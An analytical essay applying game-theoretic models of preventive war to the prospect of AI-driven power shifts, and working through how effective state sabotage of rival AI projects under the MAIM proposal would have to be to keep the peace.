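# Sabotage Threats as a Limit on AI Power Shifts

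## Why can a promise to share power fail to prevent a war?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid bargaining or fighting from a weaker position later. Since Thucydides, writers on war have traced conflicts to uneven growth, in which one power rises and another sees its advantage shrink. Artificial intelligence now raises the same worry. Several American developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, far beyond that level, may follow soon after. A state that developed such systems well before its rivals might gain power faster than any state has before, and a rival that saw this coming might prefer to fight while it still could. Under one proposed remedy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter any bid for AI dominance by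 threatening to sabotage it. Whether that could work depends on why the war would break out, and the best theory of that dates from the 1990s and 2000s.

Fear of a shift in the balance of power already exists. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, where a commission reporting to Congress proposed in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they think that fear of such a shift can make a state quick to use force in a crisis even if the fear is mistaken.

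A leading state is close to a large gain from AI. Its rival, the lagging state, can still fight on fairly even terms today but expects to lose that ability. The leading state wants to avoid a fight, so it promises to share the new wealth and respect its rival's independence if the lagging state waits. The lagging state must decide whether to wait.

### Why war is a puzzle

War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce. According to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the central question in explaining war between rational states is what stops them from reaching such a deal.

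In his illustration, two parties divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if one state would win with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and its opponent c₂ as shares of what is at stake, the first state's share can range from p − c₁ to p + c₂. The width of the range is the sum of the costs, so the range exists whenever war costs something, provided that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide the stakes finely enough.

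Several familiar explanations of war are therefore inadequate. The lack of a world government doesn't explain why the states passed over a deal that was better for both, and neither does each side's expectation that it would gain more than it lost. Fearon found two explanations that do. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so they misjudge which deals both would prefer to war. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. He allowed a third, weaker possibility, that some prizes cannot be split. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this is also a commitment problem. The states could award an indivisible prize by lottery, at the same odds that war would give them and without the destruction, but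 they have no one to make the loser accept the result.

Competition over AI involves a lot of private information. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can help to estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres but reveal little about the algorithms that run there. Better intelligence might solve that problem, but it would not solve a commitment problem, which persists even when both sides know everything.

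### The promise that nobody can enforce

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rival's growth does not by itself make war rational. The rising state is still the weaker side and would suffer badly if attacked, so it has strong reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. But once it is strong, it can demand better terms, and the declining state will have to grant them because its odds in a fight will be worse. Both sides can see this from the start. So the declining state attacks because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept", and it may do so without ever expecting an invasion.

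A promise to share power can fail to prevent a war even if the leading state is sincere and the lagging state believes it is sincere. The leading state cannot bind the government that will hold the power later, when breaking the promise will bring gains and few penalties. Fearon adds that the lagging state cannot bind itself either. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsher terms, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no need to attack now.

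Fearon's historical case is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Austria-Hungary feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint there in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, since a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage and Austria would have had to accept it. He does not claim that this logic alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the preventive motive mainly made them more willing to risk war.

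A promise to share the gains of AI looks even weaker. States keep their promises partly because others can punish them for breaking their word, for example by cutting off trade or refusing later treaties. Delaney points out that these punishments would no longer deter a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way whatever others do. Other countries would much prefer a share of AI-driven abundance to a risk of nuclear war if they could count on getting their share.

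Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. Public pledges put a government's reputation at stake, but it may have more to gain by exploiting its dominance than it would lose in reputation. Spending money up front to show good faith fails because an aggressive state would gladly spend as much, having even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals quiet until it is ready. Peace requires less reassurance if a rival doubts that dominance is possible, that the leading state will achieve it, or that it would abuse it. Patell and Guest also examine technical ways to make a promise binding. Still, where the lagging state is sure of the coming shift, they expect most ordinary assurances to fail.

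### Powell's model

How large must the shift be before waiting becomes the worse choice? Powell's version of Fearon's model gives an exact answer.

Two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period, forever. The pie stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory, income or influence. Each state values next period's pie at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of today's. At δ = 0.95, an endless run of whole pies is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today. Either state can start a war, after which the winner takes every future pie and the loser gets nothing, but the war destroys a fraction d of each pie. The leading state wins with probability p if the war starts in the first period and p + D if it starts later. D is the power shift, and both states know its size.

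Take the lagging state's choice in the first period. If it fights, it wins with probability 1 − p and then enjoys what the war has left, so its expected payoff is

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole pie. From the second period on, the leading state can get (p + D)(1 − d) per period by going to war, and it will not settle for less. That leaves the lagging state at most 1 − (p + D)(1 − d) per period, and its payoff from waiting is at most

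1 + δ[1 − (p + D)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

The lagging state fights if the first expression exceeds the second. Multiply both by 1 − δ, gather the terms, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + D)(1 − d) > 1.

With δ = 0.95 this reads (1 − p)(1 − d) + 0.95(p + D)(1 − d) > 1. For very patient states, with δ close to 1, a single period's generosity counts for nothing, p drops out, and the condition shrinks to

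D(1 − d) > d.

The left side is how much more the leading state becomes able to get by force, and the right side is the losses that peace avoids. War occurs when the left side is larger than the right.

Suppose the two sides start with even odds, p = 0.5, and war destroys a fifth of the pie, d = 0.2. The war threshold is the power shift above which the lagging state does better by fighting now. For very patient states it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At δ = 0.95 it is slightly higher, about 0.29, because getting the whole pie in the first period is worth a little to the lagging state. The payoffs at δ = 0.95 are as follows.

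| Power shift D | Most the lagging state can get by waiting | Its expected payoff from fighting now | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.88 | 8.00 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 9.36 | 8.00 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 7.84 | 8.00 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 6.32 | 8.00 | Fight |

An expected shift of 0.4, which would raise the leading state's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, therefore leads to war even if neither side keeps secrets or miscalculates.

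The peaceful deal breaks down once the leading state has grown stronger. War is initially worth 8 to each state, or 16 in total, out of a possible 20. Suppose the leading state offers the lagging state 45 per cent of every pie for ever. The deal is worth 9 to the lagging state and 11 to the leading state, so both gain. One period later, however, the leading state can expect 14.4 from a war and only 11 from keeping its promise. It demands more, and the lagging state, which now has a one-in-ten chance of winning a war, gives in.

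The same failure appears in the bargaining ranges. Before the shift, the lagging state will accept any division that gives the leading state no more than 0.6 of the pie. After the shift, the leading state will accept no less than 0.72, so no fixed division satisfies both. For patient states, the condition D(1 − d) > d means that the old and new ranges don't overlap, because the range is d wide and the shift moves it by D(1 − d).

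If anything, these figures favour peace, because they assume that after the shift the lagging state keeps everything beyond what the leading state could win by force. In Fearon's version, the rising state dictates terms and the declining state keeps only what it could expect from fighting. Under that assumption, the threshold at δ = 0.95 in the baseline example drops from 0.29 to about 0.04. So past 0.29, even the most generous terms the leading state could be held to would not prevent war.

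### Speed as well as size

Powell's general rule concerns the shift in power from one period to the next, and he stresses that the dangerous shifts are both large and rapid. A slow rise gives the leading state time to compensate its rival. While it is still growing, it can hand over everything the two states would otherwise divide in a given period. The rival receives this immediately, so it doesn't have to trust a promise.

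If the shift of 0.4 arrives in four equal steps, with everything else as before, the lagging state can collect the whole pie for four periods before it has to accept the smaller share. Waiting is then worth up to 8.27, more than the 8 it would get by attacking, so the peace holds. If the same shift arrives in a single step, waiting is worth only 6.32, and the lagging state attacks. This is why AI worries people more than an ordinary rise in national income does. Rendall and colleagues discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. A shift that sudden would leave few periods in which to compensate the lagging state.

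A slower shift in power only partly protects against war. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the model to shifts that take any number of periods and proved that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. The baseline example shows the same result. If the shift of 0.4 happens in two steps of 0.2, each below the threshold of 0.29, waiting is worth only 7.00 to the lagging state, so it still fights. Three steps raise that value to 7.65, which is still not enough to prevent war. The more patient the states are, the less a few good periods count against all the poorer ones that follow, and the more the total shift matters. Shorter periods have the same effect. If the states can revise their terms every month, they discount the next period very little, so a shift that takes a year is not slow enough to help.

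### What the model leaves out

The model treats each of its two states as a single actor. Real governments contain factions, and Powell shows that this can add a cause of war. A ruling group that expects victory to keep it in office may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what peace would preserve, even when its country would be better off at peace. Patell and Guest observe that a state's aims may change with its leaders, so a rival that trusts the current leaders has reason to wonder about the next ones. In the United States, companies rather than the government build the most advanced AI systems, though rivals may treat the two as one.

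A more serious simplification is that the winner of a war takes every future pie and the loser disappears from the game. That is hard to believe of a war between nuclear powers. Fearon himself, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that AGI would bring a sudden leap in military advantage over a nuclear-armed state. In the model, if the two sides start with even odds of winning, the power shift cannot exceed 0.5, so no shift justifies a war that destroys more than a third of the pie. A full nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than that. But the attacker's decision depends on the destruction it expects, and it may hope that a limited strike will stay limited. Patell and Guest think that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear escalation if they believed that their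 country's survival was at stake.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested a two-stage version of the model in the laboratory. In each stage, a rising player offered to divide a pie, and a declining player accepted or fought. The odds of winning favoured the declining player in the first stage and the rising player in the second. Only the declining player could start a war, so fear of being attacked could play no part. As the theory predicts, wars were rarer when the odds shifted less and when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer. Players also fought less when they could exchange messages or played the same partner repeatedly, and they almost never fought when war was very costly and the first offer generous. But these differences were much smaller than the predicted jump between certain war and certain peace. People sometimes fought when they should have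 waited, and vice versa. It therefore makes more sense to treat the threshold as a range over which war becomes more tempting than as a point where peace switches to war.

The theory is harder to test against history, because it depends on the power that leaders expected their rivals to have, while the usual data record the power that states did have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* addresses this problem with a statistical model of expectations. For AI there is no historical record. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also thought that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, which reverses the roles in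 the story above. Their judgement is consistent with the model, which gives a low probability of war if leaders expect a modest shift in power or a ruinous war.

In the baseline example, if nobody can enforce the leading state's promise, that state can also avoid war by gaining less power, which makes the promise less necessary. Fearon notes that a rising state may do well to give away or limit some of its new strength. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation", by which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as a way to remove their reason to attack. In the model, any measure that cuts the expected shift from 0.4 to 0.2 in a single step prevents war, whether the leading state chooses it or, as would happen under MAIM, its rivals do.

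## How could a threat of sabotage keep the shift in power small enough for peace?

The best-known proposal that rivals should limit the shift in power themselves dates from March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes a regime in which any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI provokes its rivals to sabotage the project. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

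In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. David Abecassis starts from that article in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. Yudkowsky's airstrikes would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM can begin without one because it relies on what frightened states would do anyway.

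### Why rivals would not sit still

A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can use it to overpower its rivals. If the state loses control, the system endangers every state. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival has reason to stop the project in either case.

Only the first danger is a commitment problem. Even a binding promise to share power would not reassure a lagging state that expected the leading state to lose control of its AI. That fear gives the lagging state a second motive for sabotage, which does not depend on the size of the power shift and which the bargaining model leaves out.

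On the first danger, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come close to Fearon's reasoning without using his terms. They write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. A state that reached this point might pull away from a rival only months behind. It would then hold a lasting advantage in inventing and fielding weapons, which they consider more important than any particular weapon. In the model's terms, a recursion makes D both large and sudden.

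Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the likely responses as a ladder. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is doing. It may then move to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the proposal reserves physical strikes as a last resort. The lower rungs let a worried state show growing alarm, and a willingness to go further, before it does anything irreversible.

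### Is this already the normal state of affairs?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default condition between AI powers, but they are inconsistent about when it begins. They write in the abstract that it already describes the superpowers' position, in the summary that the superpowers are already approaching it, and in their answers to likely questions that it may soon exist. This matters because a threat can deter a state only if the state has noticed it.

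The argument for MAIM combines a forecast with advice, and it is easy to accept one without the other. As Delaney restates it in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the forecast is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore use force to prevent it. The advice is that states should make this response orderly by agreeing on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, making their AI infrastructure more transparent, and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one does not grow into a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that follow from the forecast alone. If rivals can't see each other's progress and expect sudden breakthroughs, they may attack too early whether or not anyone has drawn up a ladder.

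The forecast depends on sabotage being possible. Hendrycks and Khoja judged in September 2025 that it was, because frontier projects needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, security at most laboratories was remarkably lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, agreed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that projects needing many thousands of advanced chips are probably both visible and vulnerable, but warned that this could change. The regime needs security strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt one another, and nobody sets security levels with that balance in mind.

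MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, a state disrupts a project because the project itself looks like an imminent threat. The disrupting state does not need to survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who was responsible, since the risk of losing the project is enough to make it less attractive. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It fits the bargaining model because the threat directly reduces the gain that the leading state expects.

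### How effective must sabotage be to prevent war?

The following arithmetic is this report's own illustration. It adds one number to Powell's model, sabotage effectiveness (s), which is the probability that sabotage stops the project before it succeeds. The other numbers come from the baseline example, in which the power shift D is 0.4. Nobody has measured s for a real AI project, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop one at all.

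For simplicity, the calculation assumes that sabotage costs the lagging state nothing and does not itself start a war, an assumption that critics of the threat's credibility would reject. It also assumes that successful sabotage ends the project permanently, and that the lagging state learns of a failure only after power has shifted. Abecassis identifies a related assumption in the proposal, that rivals can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress and that interrupting it would forestall what comes next.

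If sabotage works, the odds stay even. The leading state can then claim 0.4 of each later pie by force, which leaves the lagging state up to 0.6. If sabotage fails, the leading state can claim 0.72 and the lagging state keeps at most 0.28. On average the lagging state can therefore expect 0.28 + 0.32s of each later pie. All the later pies together are worth 19 pies today (0.95/0.05), and the lagging state can also collect the whole of the first one, so waiting is worth at most

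1 + 19(0.28 + 0.32s) = 6.32 + 6.08s.

War is worth 8. Waiting is at least as good when s is at least 1.68/6.08, or about 0.28.

The war threshold gives the same answer by a shorter route. The lagging state's payoff falls in a straight line as D rises, so a chance of 1 − s of suffering the full shift is worth exactly as much to it as a certain shift of (1 − s)D. To prevent war, that expected shift must not exceed the threshold:

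(1 − s)D ≤ threshold, or s ≥ 1 − threshold/D.

With D = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.29, this again gives 0.28. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) supports using an expected shift in place of a certain one. It proves the general condition for uncertain shifts, which is that bargaining must break down if the expected shift in what one side can secure for itself from one period to the next is ever larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

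In the baseline example, sabotage can fail seven times out of ten and still leave the lagging state better off waiting, because it only has to work often enough to bring down the average shift in power. The required success rate depends heavily on the other numbers. If the project would raise the leading state's chance of winning by 0.3, sabotage needs to work only about 4 per cent of the time, but if the project would raise it by 0.5, sabotage must work 42 per cent of the time. If the lagging state expects war to destroy only a tenth of the pie, the required rate for the baseline shift rises from 28 to 64 per cent. A government that expects a short war with little destruction therefore needs much more confidence in its saboteurs before it will wait.

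### How effective must sabotage be to stop the project?

MAIM's proponents hope for more than peace. They want the leading state not to make a bid for AI dominance at all, and whether it makes one depends on what it expects to gain and lose by trying.

If nobody disturbs the project, the leading state's claim on each later pie rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The gain of 0.32 per pie is worth 19 × 0.32 = 6.08 pies today. Sabotage reduces the expected gain to 6.08(1 − s). If the project costs k pies, the leading state goes ahead as long as 6.08(1 − s) is larger than k, and it gives up when

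s > 1 − k/6.08.

To keep the leading state from starting a project that costs one whole pie, sabotage must have an effectiveness of about 0.84, three times the level that prevents war.

| Sabotage effectiveness s | Most the lagging state can get by waiting | Its payoff from war | Leading state's expected gain from building, less the cost of 1, if peace holds | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
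| 0.1 | 6.93 | 8.00 | 4.47 | War |
| 0.2 | 7.54 | 8.00 | 3.86 | War |
| 0.5 | 9.36 | 8.00 | 2.04 | Project goes ahead and meets sabotage |
| 0.8 | 11.18 | 8.00 | 0.22 | Project goes ahead and meets sabotage |
| 0.9 | 11.79 | 8.00 | −0.39 | No project |

When s is below 0.28, the lagging state has too little hope of stopping the project and does better to fight. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best systems. Above 0.84, the threat alone stops the leading state from building, so no one has to carry it out. The Center for AI Safety suggested in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that the threat of intervention might be enough to deter in this way. In between, the two states avoid war, but the leading state builds anyway, knowing that its rival will probably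 wreck the result. At s = 0.8, it loses its project four times out of five and still expects to come out slightly ahead. Under such a peace, one country would repeatedly attack another's laboratories, and whether the peace would last in practice is a separate question.

The width of this middle range depends mostly on the project's cost relative to what it could win. A project that costs a tenth of a pie remains worthwhile until the effectiveness of sabotage reaches 0.98. One that costs three pies stops being worthwhile at 0.51, and the range disappears only at a cost of 4.4 pies. If a pie stands for a year's worth of everything that two great powers dispute, even a very expensive AI project might cost well under one. In that case, an effectiveness of 0.84 would be too low to deter it.

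Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion without the algebra. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the formula, a state that tries and fails loses k more than a state that never tried, so this objection is strongest when k is small. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to be deterred. It raises the risk of particular methods, above all a recursion, and may push the leading state towards safer ones. It also makes that state divert spending from research to protection. Both effects appear in the model. If the threat raises the cost of the project from one pie to two, the effectiveness needed to stop it falls from 0.84 to 0.67. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, so the leading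 state may be glad to pay for it.

The middle range, in which states build, sabotage and stay at peace, exists only because the baseline example assumes generous terms after the shift. Fearon's version has harsher terms, which lower the war threshold to about 0.04, so sabotage must work about 90 per cent of the time before the lagging state prefers to wait. The leading state's gain from the project is still 0.32 of each later pie, so it still gives up once sabotage works 84 per cent of the time. The middle range therefore disappears, and anything short of effective deterrence leads to war. How much room MAIM leaves for deterrence to fail without war depends on how generous the lagging state expects the winner to be.

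### What happens when an attempt fails

Sabotage with an effectiveness of 0.5 cuts the expected shift in power from 0.4 to 0.2. The actual shift is either zero, if the sabotage works, or the full 0.4, if it fails. The threat therefore limits the leading state's expected gain but not the gain it makes if the sabotage fails.

That makes no difference if the lagging state learns of the failure too late to respond, but it matters a great deal if the state learns in time. If its sabotage has failed and the odds in a war are still even, the lagging state is back at the start of the baseline example. A shift of 0.4 is certain to come, so it fights. Under Powell's general condition, it is enough for war that the expected shift is too large at any one time, as it is just after a failed attempt.

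Good information therefore changes when the danger of war arises. A lagging state that knows it will see a failure in time can always try sabotage before going to war. Even at an effectiveness of 0.1, this plan is worth 0.1 × 12.4 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.44 to it, where 12.4 is what it can get once the project is dead and 8 is what it would get by attacking at once. The lower boundary at 0.28 therefore disappears, and no one starts a war on the first day. Instead, war begins whenever sabotage fails, which happens with probability 1 − s. At an effectiveness of 0.5 the chance of war is even, although the same effectiveness looked safe when the lagging state could not see the result. A leading state that foresaw this would gain nothing from a project its rival could watch, and would not start one, but in that case the prospect of war deters it and the sabotage adds little.

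Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, and they compare the risk leaders might then accept to the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. A government whose sabotage has just failed against such a project has unusually good evidence that a large shift in power is coming.

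Reassurance can still reduce the expected shift in power after sabotage has failed, at least in the cases where Patell and Guest expect it to work, because the rival is still unsure what a dominant state would do. If the lagging state believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a dominant leading state would leave the old division of the pie alone, the shift it expects after a failed attempt is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, just inside the threshold. Waiting is then worth 8.14, so the lagging state does not fight. Before the attempt, a chance of restraint reduces the expected shift as much as an equal chance of successful sabotage.

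### Can the lagging state simply try again?

The natural repair is to make another attempt. If each one works with the same probability, and each is independent of the others, the chance that they all fail shrinks quickly. With n attempts at an effectiveness of r each, overall effectiveness is

s = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each of three sabotage attempts has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.875, which is enough to stop a project that costs one pie. If the lagging state can see each failure in time to respond, it fights only after every attempt has failed, so the risk of war is the chance that they all fail.

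| Number of attempts | Risk of war if each attempt works 30% of the time, independently | Risk of war if each works 50% of the time, independently | Risk of war if half of all projects are impenetrable and attempts work 60% of the time on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 51% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% | 50% |

The last column shows why the assumption of independence matters. A single attempt works 30 per cent of the time, as it does in the column for independent attempts at 30 per cent. But the lagging state doesn't know whether it faces a vulnerable project or an impenetrable one, whose defences will stop every attempt. After three failures, the chance that the project is impenetrable has risen from 50 to 94 per cent, and the next attempt has less than a 4 per cent chance of working. Real sabotage probably lies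 somewhere between the two cases, and closer to the last column if the victim also learns from failed attempts what to repair.

The threat also depends on rivals having time to act. Abecassis argues that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. A state might then fit in several attempts at sabotage, but it would be lucky to make one in the time Abecassis describes. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if the interval is shorter than they expect, states could set earlier limits with a wider margin of safety, provided they could verify them.

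The escalation ladder could help here because its rungs differ in kind. Defences that keep out spies and hackers do little against an air strike, so a failure low on the ladder is weak evidence about the chances higher up. This is the best argument that a sequence of different methods would be worth more than repeated use of one. But each step up is more likely to start the war that sabotage was meant to prevent, and once a lagging state has used up the quiet methods, it has only violent ones left, which would be hard to distinguish from acts of war. *Against racing to AGI* describes a future in which frontier projects resist cyberattack and every other form of covert interference, so that deterrence depends solely on the threat of missile strikes, and calls that situation dangerously unstable.

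The leading state can also try again after sabotage. So far, successful sabotage has been assumed to end the project for good, but a government that has lost a data centre or a year of research still has its scientists and its money. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this, since they present MAIM as a way to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

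Suppose, then, that the leading state starts a fresh project in every period until one succeeds, and that the lagging state learns of a failure only once power has shifted. Until then the lagging state can collect the whole pie each time, which is the most anyone could offer it. If W is what waiting is worth, then

W = 1 + 0.95[sW + (1 − s) × 5.6],

where 5.6 is the value of keeping 0.28 of every pie after the shift. At an effectiveness of 0.5, W is only 6.97, compared with 9.36 when a single success settled the matter, and the lagging state fights. It prefers to wait only when s is at least 0.74. As with Krainin's slow shifts, postponing the change does not remove the motive for war.

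The leading state's threshold changes much less. It now has to give its rival enough in every period to keep it waiting, as well as pay for the project, so it gives up when sabotage effectiveness reaches about 0.79 instead of 0.84. The range in which imperfect sabotage can keep the peace has shrunk from between 0.28 and 0.84 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Even within that range, at an effectiveness of 0.75, the lagging state has only about a 24 per cent chance of stopping five projects in a row.

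## Would a lagging state carry out the threat?

So far, the assumption has been that sabotage costs the lagging state nothing and never starts a war. In reality, it could be expensive and could start one. If the leading state expects its rival to back down, it will go ahead with its project, so the threat matters only if the lagging state would gain by carrying it out when the moment came.

### When sabotage is worth its price

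Suppose a project will succeed unless the lagging state acts. Success would let the leading state claim a further D(1 − d) of every later pie. Sabotage prevents that loss with probability s, so on average it saves the lagging state sD(1 − d) of every later pie. The lagging state pays for it once, at a cost of K pies, which includes the damage it expects from retaliation. The threat is credible when

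δ/(1 − δ) × sD(1 − d) > K.

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the terms of this condition. As in the baseline example, the later pies are worth 19 pies today and war would destroy a fifth of each. If sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, stopping a power shift of 0.4 is worth 19 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 3.6 pies. Stopping a shift of 0.05 is worth less than half a pie. The threat is therefore most credible where the lagging state fears the largest shift.

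When the shift is large, the lagging state will choose sabotage only if it is better than war as well as doing nothing. In the baseline example, war is worth 8 to the lagging state and doing nothing is worth 6.32. Sabotage that works 60 per cent of the time raises the value of waiting to 9.97, less its cost, so it beats war only if it costs less than about 2 pies. At a cost of 3 pies, sabotage would still be better than doing nothing, but war would be better still, so a leading state would be wrong to think itself safe because sabotage looked too expensive.

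The condition also assumes that successful sabotage stops the project for good. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move model training elsewhere. If sabotage only delays a shift of 0.4 by five periods, it is worth about 0.8 pies instead of 3.6, and a one-period delay is worth less than 0.2. A lagging state might therefore be unwilling to give up one pie for a delay, even if it would do so to end the project.

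Retaliation is probably the largest part of K. Suppose that sabotage carries some risk of a ruinous war and has no other cost. The lagging state will accept that risk if it is smaller than

G/(A + G + L),

where G is the gain from sabotage, A is what the state would get by doing nothing, and L is the value of whatever the war would destroy besides its share of the pies, such as its cities. The table again assumes that sabotage works 60 per cent of the time.

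| Power shift D | Gain from sabotage, in pies | Highest acceptable risk of ruinous war if L = 0 | Highest acceptable risk if L = 100 pies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.82 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 3.65 | 37% | 3.3% |

Leaders who cared only about the stakes of the dispute would accept a risk of more than one in three to stop the largest shift, while those who put a high value on their cities would accept a risk of at most about one in thirty.

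Burdette and Demelash, of the American research organisation RAND, list similar factors without a formula. They think the pressure for a preventive attack depends on the shift in power leaders expect, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The condition above omits the last factor, but it is easy to add. Leaders who expect to fight sooner or later will count only part of a war's losses against sabotage, because they think they would have suffered many of them anyway.

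*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* argues that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Clark (2025) argued in *Import AI 430* that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared.

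### How large would the shift be?

Fearon, whose theory of preventive war underlies the argument, thinks AI would shift power between nuclear states very little. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only if it let its owner destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against that arsenal.

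A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chances. The defender can add decoys and choose its moves by tossing a coin in private, so that even a highly intelligent enemy could not predict them. To guard against cyberattacks on the systems that control its weapons, it can disconnect those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. A perfect missile shield, even if physics allowed one, would encourage rivals to deliver their bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small devices into the country in advance. Fearon thinks that only something like highly effective mind control could get round all these measures.

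Fearon's best example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it, but its arsenal now makes it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. Vast economic growth from AI would therefore give a state little extra ability to conquer or coerce a nuclear rival.

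If he is right, D is small for the most important stakes, and sabotage isn't worth much risk. He does expect AI to matter for lesser stakes. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, for example, and the first state to get such a capability might have time to use it before others adapted. He also admits that a somewhat better chance of a successful first strike could make a crisis more dangerous, since each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

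Hendrycks and Khoja instead fear that a recursion would bring a lasting advantage in inventing weapons, which they think might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead in AI could become durable because AI can help build better AI. Delaney describes how this might happen. The leading state could use its better systems to interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up an economic and industrial advantage, and later turn that into a military one.

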